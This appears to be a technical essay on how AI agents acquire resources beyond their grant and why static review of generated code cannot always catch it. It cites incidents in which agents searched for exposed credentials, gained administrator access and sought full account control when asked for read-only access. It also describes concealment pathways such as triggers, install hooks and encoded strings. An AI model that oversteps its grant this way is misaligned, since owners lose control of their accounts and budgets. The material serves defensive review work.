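# Hidden resource acquisition in generated code and the limits of static review

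## Resource acquisition and the review of generated code

Resource acquisition occurs when a program obtains computing power, credentials, money, network reach or lasting processes without permission. The problem is pressing for software written by AI systems, because an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a command line) can write and run a script within seconds, often with access to a person's account and a company's cloud budget. Many organisations therefore review such code before it runs, which works when its behaviour is clear from the text, but in much software it is not. AI agents have already acquired resources without being asked to. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports an agent that opened an outbound tunnel during its training. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe agents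 at OpenAI that searched for exposed credentials, used them, and gained administrator access to an internal package repository.

### Consumption, acquisition and the grant

A component acquires a resource when it obtains something beyond its grant, which is the stated set of resources it may use, with amounts and an end time. Suppose an AI system has written a component to build a sales report, and the component's grant is one four-core machine for one hour. If it keeps all four cores busy for the whole hour, that is resource consumption, because the grant covers that use. It acquires a resource if it calls `request_machine()`, a fictional function that rents a second machine, or if it saves a credential (a password, key or token that opens access to something) that still works after the job has ended.

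Whether a resource falls outside the grant does not depend on its cost. A second machine that sits idle for a minute is outside the grant, even though it may cost less than four busy cores that are within it.

The nearest published model of such a grant is the "scope of autonomy" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, which OpenAI reorganised a year later, a scope has fields for the allowed tools, maximum cost and latest time, and must include a shutdown timer. The document bars high-risk activities, including resource acquisition, unless instructions explicitly authorise them. An agent that needs more than its scope allows must ask, even if going ahead seems to be in the user's interest.

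A component can often do far more than it is permitted to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a component's effective authority as every operation that it can cause the surrounding systems to perform at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool in its reach. The paper's example is a coding assistant that holds a broad access token for GitHub. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository. The report builder could easily be in the same position. If its machine holds a cloud token that allows it to request fifty machines, the cloud platform will accept `request_machine()`, but the call is still acquisition because the owner granted only one machine.

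Some misuse stays within the permissions an agent has been granted. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) measures authority against the task and counts any action beyond the reasonable minimum as an error. By that standard, a report builder with write access to the sales database errs when it writes where reading would be enough, even though it acquires nothing. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that a wide range of mainstream models chose over-privileged tools in simulated tasks where a weaker tool was enough. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure that 6 of 11 agents picked the over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time across 544 scenarios.

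An outsider can also persuade an agent to use its resources for the outsider's benefit, for instance by training a stranger's model on the company's graphics processors. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Access*, ran 900 such prompts in simulated environments that logged each tool call. Average success ranged from 70.0% to 89.6% across four models, and was 62.4 to 84.0 percentage points higher than for attempts to make the agent hand over the resource itself. Checking resource use against the grant does little to catch this. If the report builder had run a stranger's job on its one machine, the check would show four cores used for one hour, which is within the grant. An owner can write a purpose into the grant, but it is much harder to establish whom a computation serves than to count machines.

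### Borderline cases

Report builders often start worker processes, which are extra programs that share the work. Running four workers on four cores counts as consumption, because they use the granted machine and stop when the job stops. A worker that detaches itself and keeps running after the hour ends is a lasting process that nobody granted. This can happen on a shared server, but not on a machine that the platform destroys after the hour. Workers that are AI agents need more care, because they can make their own requests. OpenAI puts spawning sub-agents on the same restricted list as resource acquisition, and limits any authorised sub-agent to the scope of the agent that started it.

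A cache, meaning saved intermediate results that speed up the next run, is harder to classify. Strictly, a file that stays on shared storage after the hour takes up space past the end time, so the component has acquired a little storage. Few owners would mind, and the sensible fix is to add a directory, a size limit and a deletion date to the grant. The contents of the cache deserve more attention than its size. A saved table of last month's sales only makes the next run faster, but a saved login token gives the next run access, and a saved script that a scheduled job will pick up gives the component another process.

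Asking for more quota through the approved form is not acquisition, because the component holds nothing new until the owner answers, and approval enlarges the grant. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states the rule: an agent "should infer helpful steps, but it should not invent new authority". The case is less clear when software handles the request. Parkinson and colleagues propose such an arrangement but have not yet tested how well it works. The owner fixes an outer limit in advance, and the agent asks for extensions within it. A separate issuer decides on each request, gives each extension an expiry time and deducts it from a budget that refills slowly. Repeated requests use more of the budget. An automatic approval under those rules is a real grant, since the owner wrote the rules and the agent cannot change them. If the component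 could also approve its own request, a second machine obtained that way would be an acquisition.

All of this assumes a written grant. Often there is only a plain-language request, and a reviewer has to decide whether the agent may take what the request doesn't mention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one approach for the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run, and treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised the danger but treated a loosely related remark as consent. In one case, it accepted a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Written amounts leave less room for that mistake. Overreach is also clear when the request is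 specific. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it sought a role with full administrative control of the account.

### What a generated component contains

A generated component is a script, tool, skill or configuration that an AI system writes for an agent to run. It usually has several files. The report builder might include a hundred lines of code, a configuration file that names the database, a list of outside packages for an installer to fetch, and a page of instructions on when to run it and what to do if a table is missing. Any of these could introduce a call to `request_machine()`.

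Written instructions matter most in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and helper scripts that an agent loads and follows. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill as a directory with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a description, followed by free text that can direct the agent to run scripts, contact outside services or change local files. The agent uses the description to judge whether the skill suits its task, but no mechanism checks that the free text keeps to that description.

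Reading a skill's scripts alone is not enough. Its instructions can guide actions that no bundled script implements, and *Scan Before You Install* (2026) gives the example of an agent that executes commands it finds on a web page. The same paper points out that one skill's output can alter what another skill does, so even a complete reading of one package may miss something. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) notes that a malicious publisher can plant harmful content in the description, instructions, scripts and reference files, so it analyzes all of them together.

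### Who reviews it before it runs

Static review means judging code and its accompanying files without running them. Runtime monitoring, which observes a program as it runs and sometimes blocks it, comes later in a component's life. Static reviewers differ mainly in what they read:

- Rule-based scanners read the text for known patterns, such as the names of functions that start programs or open connections.
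- Data-flow analysis reads the paths that values take through a program, for instance from a stored password to a network connection.
- AI reviewers read code and instructions as language, along with whatever context their operators supply.
- People read the proposed change or the permission prompt, and bring their own knowledge of what the job is for.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 11 detection tools for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and shows how literal the first kind of reading can be. One scanner has a list of 56 functions in ten permission categories and flags any package that uses one. Another raised alarms because a package's documentation contained the names of download commands. A third, GuardDog, looks for a complete path from a sensitive source to a network destination, which is stronger evidence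 that something is wrong.

Tools for checking agent skills tend to combine detection methods. Chen and Ji (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, score a skill on suspicious patterns, statistical anomalies, data flow, unusual imports and any mismatch between the code's capabilities and the skill's stated purpose, and they conclude that static analysis alone is still insufficient. In a scan of 98,380 skills, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) added a language model to the pattern rules, because harmful instructions in free text vary too much in wording for patterns to catch.

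How well an AI reviewer performs depends heavily on the context it is given. Guo and colleagues compared a tool that asks a model to judge code in isolation with one that first retrieves known malware for comparison. Both used the same underlying model, but the second did far better. Anthropic instead withholds some material. Its checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision.

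Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure does not by itself prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands they are asked to approve one after another.

### Capability and intent

All of these reviewers face the same difficulty. Guo and colleagues define capability as what a function makes possible and intent as the purpose it serves, and observe that the call itself never reveals intent. For example, ordinary build scripts and attackers' remote-control sessions both use the standard JavaScript function for starting another program. A scanner that flags every call with such a capability overwhelms its users with false alarms, while one that flags only calls with firm evidence of bad intent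 misses attacks.

When code acquires resources, reviewers can rely partly on the program's grant instead of judging the author's intent. In a service whose owner lets it rent up to ten machines as traffic rises, `request_machine()` is routine. The same line in the report builder violates its grant, so a reviewer can reject it without judging what the author wanted. General-purpose calls remain difficult. A line that starts another program might start a chart renderer, or it might start the cloud provider's command-line tool to order a second machine. The reviewer needs to know which it does before checking it against the grant.

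### Concealment and ordinary indirection

Reviewers may miss code that acquires resources because someone has hidden it, but perhaps more often they miss it because software is indirect. Programs load plug-ins by name, read settings from files and call libraries that call other libraries. For example, a program that builds reports might call a helper to prepare its working environment, and the helper, several layers down, might rent another machine whenever the job queue is long. Someone reviewing only the report builder would see no request for a machine, even though nobody concealed it.

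Malicious code is often undisguised. Guo and colleagues examined 6,420 malicious npm packages and found no evasion technique in 80.3% of them. They searched with 53 pattern rules and had an expert check each match, so they would have missed any disguise the rules didn't anticipate, and the true share without evasion is probably somewhat lower. Suspicious-looking code is also often benign. In the same study, long encoded strings and function names that one detector treats as dangerous were more common in benign packages than in malicious ones. Part of that difference may be due to size, since the benign sample came from the most popular packages, which have larger codebases. Even so, a reviewer who relies on whether code looks suspicious will reject a lot of benign software and approve attacks written in plain code.

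Reviewers also do not need to know why an agent overstepped. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons: the agent is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, planted text has hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own. In all four cases, the defence is to block the action. In one incident from the company's log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. It was probably trying to be helpful, but any token it found that way would still have been an acquisition. The motive matters only afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to correct a prompt, retrain a model or ban a publisher.

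### The pathways

A pathway is a route by which acquiring behaviour reaches execution. The plain call to `request_machine()` in the main program is the easy case, because any competent reviewer can see it. The others are harder to see:

- The program puts a command together from pieces while it runs, and the finished command appears nowhere in its text.
- A configuration file, a build step or an install hook (a command that a package manager runs automatically while installing a package) executes code outside the main program.
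- A trigger, meaning a condition that must hold before a piece of code acts, holds the acquiring step back until a certain date or until the program finds itself on a certain kind of machine.
- A dependency or a downloaded file changes after the reviewer has approved the component.
- Written instructions lead a model to make the acquiring call at run time, although no code in the component contains it.

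## Why reading a program cannot always show what it will do

All of these pathways break the same rule, that the component never acquires a resource outside its grant, on any input or at any step of its run. Computer scientists call this a safety property, a rule that some bad thing never happens. Any violation shows up in a finite record of the run. If the report builder calls `request_machine()` at its ten-thousandth step, a log of ten thousand steps proves the violation. Likewise, if a worker process is still running at minute 61, after the grant has ended, a 61-minute log shows it.

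A log cannot prove that a program complies, because the program may make a forbidden call at the next step. Someone who reads the code can instead reason about all the steps at once. This works for a great deal of software, but there is a short proof that it does not work for every program.

### A program that no checker can certify

The proof rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The contrary program then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When given its own text, it does the opposite of the procedure's answer, so that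 answer is always wrong and the procedure cannot exist.

Now take a two-line version of the report builder, and leave the one-hour limit aside for the moment:

```
run(puzzle)
request_machine()
```

Here `puzzle` stands for any computation that works only in its own memory.

1. The second line runs only if the puzzle ends, so the program is safe exactly when the puzzle never ends.
2. Suppose a checker certifies every safe program and no unsafe one. It may take as long as it likes, and it need not answer at all when a program is unsafe.
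3. Give the two-line program to the checker and, at the same time, run the puzzle on another computer.
4. If the puzzle ends, the other computer shows it. If the puzzle never ends, the checker eventually issues a certificate. One or the other must happen, so this arrangement settles, for any puzzle, whether it ends.
5. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) makes this argument about a gatekeeper that judges programs written by an AI assistant, and credits the construction to earlier work on containing superintelligent AI. The gatekeeper has the rule, all of the code and unlimited time, so it does not fail for lack of information.

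One short, readable program in the paper searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. Certifying that it never will means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists. Searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found none, so the program would pass any test a reviewer could practically run. Pérez-Acle ran a version for up to a million steps and saw no violation. A control program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million produced a violation at step 1,001. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle only the program that depends on it, and programs built on other puzzles would remain uncertified.

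### Rice's theorem and what evidence can settle

Machine requests are one case of a general result. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, considered properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether a file contains the characters `request_machine`, which any search tool can answer. But it does cover whether the program ever makes that call, because that is a question about behaviour. Rice also remarked that special methods would exist for particular functions, and most static analysis consists of such methods.

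Requiring every run to finish does not help in general, since Rice proved the same result for functions that give an answer on every input. Suppose the report builder takes a number *n*, runs the puzzle for *n* steps, and calls `request_machine()` only if the puzzle has ended by then. Every run of this program finishes, but the program is safe for all values of *n* only if the puzzle never ends, and nobody can determine that in general. A reviewer who knows the exact input can find out what the program does with it from one complete run.

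Pérez-Acle separates proving a program safe from proving it unsafe, a distinction Rice's theorem does not make. He asks which verdicts can always be supported by a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. The certificate for a violation is the number of steps after which the forbidden call occurs, and anyone can check it by running the program for that long. Monitoring a program as it runs will therefore eventually catch any violation. No system of certificates for compliance can cover every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one.

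A finite record of a program's run can show that the program has requested a machine, since nothing it does later can undo the request, but cannot show that it never will while it is still running. Pérez-Acle proves that neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed for a rule that every request must eventually get an answer, or for a rule that the published output must not depend on a secret. Under the first rule, an answer to one request does not guarantee an answer to the next, and a program that has not yet answered may only be slow.

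This makes "gives back every machine eventually" a bad rule to write into the grant, because no finite log can show a breach. "Gives back every machine within an hour" is a safety property, so a log can show a breach once the hour has passed. Pérez-Acle also advises rule writers to require something that the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A log can prove that the report builder filed a statement of the resources it would use, but not that the statement was true.

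A checker that never certifies an unsafe program must also fail to certify infinitely many safe ones, at least one of which is only slightly longer than the checker itself. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety and makes a forbidden call only if it finds one. The checker cannot issue the certificate, because the program would then make the call, so the program is safe but uncertified. Pérez-Acle built programs of this kind for four simple checkers, between 64 and 409 characters long. No checker certified the program built for it, and none of the programs made the forbidden call within 100,000 steps.

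The result also applies to AI reviewers, even though they are less rigid than rule-based tools. If a reviewer that used chance were right with a probability of at least two thirds on every program, it could be turned into a deterministic checker that was always right, which is impossible. An AI reviewer can still meet the weaker standard of being right about most of the programs it reviews.

### What a time limit changes

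The report builder's grant lasts one hour, so if the input is known, a gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for that hour and see whether it calls `request_machine()`. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be right about every program and also always be much faster than running it.

The proof again uses a contrary program. It runs the checker on its own code, then makes the forbidden call if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict within the limit, the verdict is wrong, so a checker that is always right must use roughly the whole limit on this program. The contrary program needs only a few hundred characters. In a simulation with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on the contrary programs written for them. The checker that ran each program for the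 full limit was right every time. The seven faster ones, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, were wrong at every limit.

A quicker static check must therefore sometimes err or decline to answer. That is acceptable, because a gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. Let *P* be the set of all safe programs, *O* the set the gatekeeper must admit, and *A* the set it does admit. The gatekeeper admits every program it must and no unsafe ones when *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when an algorithm can decide membership in some such *A*.

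For the sales reports, *O* might be every program made from an approved template, and *A* every program that uses only a short list of reading and charting operations. A harmless program that uses any other operation has to wait or go back for changes. This approach fails if the owner insists on admitting every safe program, since *A* would then have to equal *P*. Restricted languages for generated code take the approach further. The Linux kernel already uses it for small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, which it accepts only if its verifier can prove them safe.

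A crude list can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested one on every possible toy machine with three, four and five states, a setting small enough for exact answers. The list admitted only machines that did not contain the forbidden operation. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. Real verifiers examine more than whether an operation is present, so these figures apply to this particular list and not to cautious checks in general.

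### What analysers, monitors and rewriters can enforce

Static analysis can enforce some rules by rejecting a program before it runs, while other methods monitor the program as it runs or rewrite it. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider worked out which rules each of these methods can enforce.

| Mechanism | How it works | Rules it can enforce | Example for the report builder |
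|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Accepts or rejects a program, in finite time, before it runs | Those that an algorithm can decide for every program | Requests no machine in its first 100 steps |
| Execution monitor | Watches the run and intervenes before a forbidden event | Those whose violations an algorithm can always find, if the monitor can intervene in time and without breaking the rule itself | Never requests a second machine |
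| Program rewriting | Changes a program before it runs so that it must obey the rule, and preserves the behaviour of programs that already did | Every rule that a monitor can enforce, and some that no monitor can | Behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

Static analysis in this sense may include trial runs, as long as they are certain to finish. For example, an analyser can decide whether a program ends within 100 steps by running it for 100 steps on every possible input of 100 symbols. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are about 10³⁰ such inputs, so a rule can belong to the static class and still be infeasible to check by that method.

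The rule against requesting a second machine has the same form as an example in the paper, that a program must never write to the boot sector of a disk. No static analysis can enforce the boot-sector rule exactly for all programs. A monitor can, because it only has to check the program's next step and stop the program before it makes the forbidden write. A rewriter gets the same result by inserting a check into the program itself.

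Rewriting can also enforce rules that a monitor cannot. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory with a secret file in it, and a rule that an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor would have to compare the actual run with an imagined one, and it might wait forever for the two to match. A rewriter changes the directory listing to leave out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. The rewriter does not have to determine which kind of program it is changing. However, Hamlen and colleagues also prove that no rewriter can enforce certain rules.

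Hamlen and colleagues used an example about allocating resources to show that monitors can do less than earlier theory had claimed. A service lends a program a resource and cannot take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The owner wants to forbid any program from sending that signal if it might still use the resource. A monitor can detect a violation only when the first program uses the resource again, which is too late to prevent the harm because another program may already have it. A monitor that detects a rented machine from the cloud provider's bill is also too late, while one that sits in front of `request_machine()` can block the call.

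A monitor can also act only on the events it receives. If opening a machine doesn't send it an event, more computing power won't help. Even for rules that a monitor can enforce, static analysis has the advantages that it doesn't slow the program down and that it finds a problem before there is any half-finished work to undo.

### How practical analysers live with undecidability

Møller and Schwartzbach conclude in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation* that an automatic tool for any interesting property must fail on some programs, by never finishing, missing violations or raising false alarms. Most analysers need to finish, so their designers choose between missing violations and raising false alarms. To report results honestly, a tool needs three verdicts: safe, unsafe and unknown.

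An analyser that over-approximates covers every run the program could have, plus some it could not. If none of those runs breaks the rule, the program is safe. If one does, it may be a real run or one that the approximation added, so the verdict is "unknown", which many tools report as a warning. An analyser that under-approximates covers only some of the real runs, as testing does. Any violation it finds is real, but if it finds none, the verdict is still "unknown".

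Suppose a company has between one and eight sales regions. The report builder starts a worker for each region and would rent another machine if it had more regions than workers:

```
regions = count_regions()   # between 1 and 8
workers = regions
if regions > workers:
    request_machine()
```

The two numbers are always equal, so the program never makes the call. An interval analysis, which records only the range of each variable, cannot establish this. It finds that `regions` and `workers` each lie between 1 and 8, which leaves open the impossible case of eight regions and one worker. An octagon analysis also records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. It finds that `regions` minus `workers` is always zero, so the call cannot happen.

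If somebody changes the second line to `workers = min(regions, 6)`, perhaps to save memory, the program rents a machine whenever the company has seven or eight regions.

| Check | `workers = regions` | `workers = min(regions, 6)` |
|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | Unknown | Unknown |
| Octagon analysis | Safe | Unknown |
| Test with three regions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Test with seven regions | Unknown | Unsafe |

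The interval analysis flags both the harmless program and the harmful one, and people learn to ignore a tool that raises false alarms. The test with three regions finds nothing wrong with either program, and somebody in a hurry will take that as a pass. Running both the octagon analysis and the test with seven regions gives the right answer for each program. Eight tests would cover this example completely, but only because the input has eight possible values.

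More precise analysis takes more time and memory, and the added precision has to be of the right kind. Cousot (2000) illustrates this with the division 1/(x + 1 − y), where a coarse abstraction leaves open whether the divisor can be zero and a finer one rules it out. Some analysers used in industry raise few or no false alarms, but they are designed for specific families of programs and properties. Model checking, which explores a program's states exhaustively, can run into a combinatorial explosion in the number of states.

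Pattern-based scanners, like those used on package registries, raise false alarms and can also miss a call that a program makes under another name. When a scanner finds nothing, the correct verdict is "unknown", but an approval process may well record it as "safe".

The strictest policy is to refuse every program the analyser marks "unknown". If the analyser over-approximates correctly, this keeps out all unsafe programs but also refuses some safe ones, such as the first version above. An AI system can often rewrite a refused component within seconds, here by deleting the test that can never succeed, so refusal may be less of a burden for generated code than for code that a person spent a week on. Repeated attempts are harmless if the analyser never certifies an unsafe program. If it sometimes misses violations, every resubmission is another chance for one to get through, even if the author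 isn't trying to exploit it. Owners who cannot tolerate so many refusals can run the unknown programs under a monitor and accept the overhead of its checks.

### Finite machines and typical code

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem does not strictly apply to them. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it has not made the forbidden call after that many steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A checker could therefore decide in principle whether the program ever makes the call by running it for that many steps. With 64 bits of memory, at a billion steps a second, this would take about 585 years, and the report builder's machine has billions of bits. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take time of this order on some program, and must use at least roughly as much memory as the programs it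 checks.

A better objection is that we can learn little about ordinary code from contrary programs and unsolved conjectures. Pérez-Acle's largest simulation supports this objection. It drew 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all. About 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those committed a violation almost at once, with the median first violation between steps 2 and 6. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, 8-step tests missed 30.2%, 16-step tests missed 2.9% and 32-step tests missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Short programs were also easy to certify. In a separate run through all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language, methods that never certify an unsafe program certified 98.2% as safe.

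These results are good evidence that undecidability rarely prevents analysis by accident, but weaker evidence about generated software, because the programs tested were tiny, random sequences of instructions for a simple machine with no files, network or calendar. A random program seldom delays its actions, whereas a real report builder may have a routine that runs only at month-end, and an attacker can choose any delay. Pérez-Acle also concludes that the obstruction is adversarial rather than typical, and makes no claim about how often deployed agents fail.

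For ordinary generated code, missing information is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability. The theorems assume a gatekeeper that has the whole program and a fixed set of tools. A person reviewing the report builder may not have the settings it will read at run time or the version of a package that the installer will fetch next week.

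## Commands put together while the program runs

A search for known words finds `request_machine` only where the full name appears in a file, but programs often build names as they run. The report builder might let its user choose between a bar chart and a line chart, join "draw_" to the choice, and run the function with that name. This saves the programmer a few lines and hides nothing, but the same technique can produce the name of any function, including one that rents a machine.

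Suppose `call_by_name()` is another fictional function, which runs the function whose name it receives. Each of these lines could request a machine, and a search of the main program for `request_machine` would find none of them:

```
call_by_name("request_" + "machine")   # joined from constants
call_by_name(settings.next_step)       # set in another file
call_by_name(read_input())             # supplied during the run
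```

Commands and network addresses raise the same difficulty, since a program handles both as text and can assemble them in the same three ways.

### What analysis can recover

Constant propagation resolves the first line. The analyser records which expressions have known values and computes the results of operations on them. Both halves of the name are constants, so the analyser joins them, and the reviewer can check `request_machine` against the grant as if the author had written it out. If a program picks between two constants, the analyser can keep both. *Synode* (Staicu, Pradel and Livshits, 2018) presents such an analysis for Node.js, the main platform for running JavaScript outside a browser. One of its examples joins "messages.backup_" to either "pics" or "other", depending on a file's extension. The analysis recovers both results but cannot determine which one a given run will use.

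The method also works on encoded text, as long as the encoded text is a constant. Some programs keep their strings in a scrambled table and fetch each one through a lookup function. *CASCADE* (2025) describes a Google tool that makes such JavaScript readable. The tool runs the program's lookup function in a JavaScript engine and uses the results in constant propagation. This is no longer strictly static review, because the tool executes a small part of the program.

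Tools sometimes miss even easy cases. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) describes a short Java program that stores a class name in a variable on one line and uses the variable on the next. OPAL, a widely used framework for analysing Java, failed to connect the two and dropped the call from its results without warning.

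The second line needs data-flow analysis, because the name is in another file. An analyser can start at the call and trace its argument backwards. *Spinner* (2021) does this for functions that execute commands, following values through function arguments and global variables back to their origin. If `settings.next_step` has one constant value and no other code changes it, this kind of analysis can report the name. The trace stops wherever the analyser has no model of the code in between. One program that Rafieian and colleagues studied stored a value in a map (a structure that holds values under keys) and retrieved it later. The Java framework WALA had no model of maps in the configuration they used, so it could not trace the value through the map.

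No analysis of the code can resolve the third line, because the program receives the value only when it runs. The value may come from a user, from the environment (settings that the operating system passes to a program) or from a server's reply. Even a simple analyser can still report where the value enters, and the reviewer can then ask who controls that source.

An analyser can also recover the fixed part of a partly unknown value. Staicu and colleagues describe each argument as a template, a sequence of constant pieces and holes for the unknown parts. For example, `call_by_name("draw_" + read_input())` has the template "draw_" followed by a hole. Nobody can tell from the code which function will run, but its name starts with "draw_", so it is not `request_machine`. The reviewer still has to read every function whose name starts that way, in case one of them makes the request.

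### Dynamic evaluation and reflection

`call_by_name()` is a simple case of reflection, which lets a program look up functions, classes or fields by name while it runs. Dynamic evaluation goes further and runs text as code. JavaScript and Python both have a function called `eval` for this.

A plain word search sometimes finds a call inside `eval` that a more sophisticated tool misses. *Fakeium* (2024) notes that common JavaScript parsers treat the text passed to `eval` as an ordinary string and do not parse its contents by default. A search for `request_machine` finds the name in `eval("request_machine()")`, but an analyser that relies on the parser's output misses the call unless its designers made it parse the string too.

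Many analyses depend on a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. Researchers test these maps by running a program and checking how many of the calls that occur are on the map. *DyPyBench* (2024) tested the static tool PyCG this way on 39 Python projects and found that PyCG had mapped only 49% of the calls. That figure exaggerates the problem for someone looking for machine requests, because 59% of the called functions missing from the map were methods of built-in types, such as the one that strips spaces from text. Roughly 12% of the mismatches arose because PyCG and the tool recording the calls gave the same function different names.

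Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, examined a more serious error. They used Joern, a code analysis tool, to find functions that seemed unreachable, then ran the programs to check. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, Joern's call graph reached only 11 of 134 functions, but 113 of the other 123 ran. In a second program, Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. These rates are weak evidence about Python in general, because the study chose programs on which Joern disagreed with a call graph built by hand.

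asciinema stores a class for each of its subcommands, such as record and play, and later creates an instance of the one the user asked for and runs it. The program passes the class itself as a value and doesn't compute a name. Joern did not link the two steps, so it missed much of the code they lead to. Adding four missing links restored 50 of the 113 functions.

Suppose the report builder chose its export format this way, and one of the exporters called `request_machine()`. A word search would find the call in plain text, but a tool that filters out findings in code it considers unreachable would then discard the result. This nearly happened with real warnings in asciinema, where Joern's graph marked five security findings as unreachable even though all five were in functions that ran.

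JavaScript programs can also create an object's functions under computed names. The web framework Express loops over a list of words such as "get" and "post" and defines a function for each. An application that calls `app.get` therefore uses a function whose name appears nowhere in its definition. Laursen, Xu and Møller (2024) explain in *Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* that an analyser can either assume such a definition might affect any name, which makes the results too vague to use on large programs, or ignore it and miss calls. Their starting analyser ignored such definitions and found, on average, 75.9% of the calls that occurred in 36 projects.

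They then ran parts of each program in advance, including its library setup code, and recorded which function ended up under which name. With these records the average rose to 88.1%, and in one project the figure rose from 40.1% to 98.0%. The method works because library setup usually runs the same way whatever the input. It would help much less when a name comes from the user's request.

An omission is less dangerous if the tool reports it, because the reviewer then knows that the code's safety is unknown and doesn't assume the code is safe. Rafieian and colleagues used an AI agent to find out why three Java frameworks had missed particular calls, and to add a warning at the responsible place in each framework. On eight new programs, the warnings covered between 75% and 83% of the causes of missed calls.

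### Encoded strings in malicious Python packages

Attackers also put commands together at run time, mostly in a simple way. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) ran a detector for 37 days on new releases in PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. It found 92 malicious packages, of which 40 (about 43%) contained disguised code.

| Technique | Packages, out of 92 |
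|---|---|
| Base64 or a related standard encoding | 40 |
| Hexadecimal encoding | 6 |
| Split or reordered strings | 2 |
| Strings stored as arrays of bytes | 1 |
| Module loaded through a function call | 1 |

Some packages used more than one technique, but all 40 used a standard encoding. Anyone can reverse such an encoding without a key, and if the encoded text is a constant in the file, a tool can do it automatically. Few packages joined strings from pieces, the textbook way to defeat a keyword search.

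These counts cover only what the detector found, which was 42.6% of the 216 malicious packages known to be in that feed. They also depend on the study's own search patterns, so they leave out any disguise those patterns did not cover. Attackers often upload near-copies of the same code, so the packages are not independent cases. The study grouped its finds into 22 campaigns.

In an earlier feed from late 2024, the share was lower, at 66 of 254 packages (26%). The difference may not reflect a trend, because the researchers had set the detector to flag more packages in the earlier period. The detector scores signs of disguise among other features, so the stricter later setting may have favoured disguised packages. Either way, most of the malicious packages it found had no disguise that the patterns could match.

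An encoded string is also weak evidence against a component, since long encoded strings were more common in the benign npm packages than in the malicious ones. The sensible response is to decode the string and check the result against the grant. These figures also don't show how often AI systems write such code. An agent that exceeds its grant while trying to finish a task has no obvious reason to encode anything, and computed names in its code are more likely to come from ordinary programming habits.

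### Refusing calls that nobody can resolve

A reviewer can close much of this pathway without working out the missing values, by refusing every call that starts a process, evaluates text or contacts the network unless its argument is a constant or comes from a fixed list. Calls to functions by computed name need the same treatment. *JSAI* (2014) treats `eval` similarly. Its analyser warns if the program could call `eval` at all, without trying to model what the text would do.

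The rule works because the question for the reviewer is whether any possible value falls outside the grant, and a short list answers that even when the actual value is unknown. The report builder could choose its output like this:

```
steps = {"chart": draw_chart, "table": write_table}
steps[read_input()]()
```

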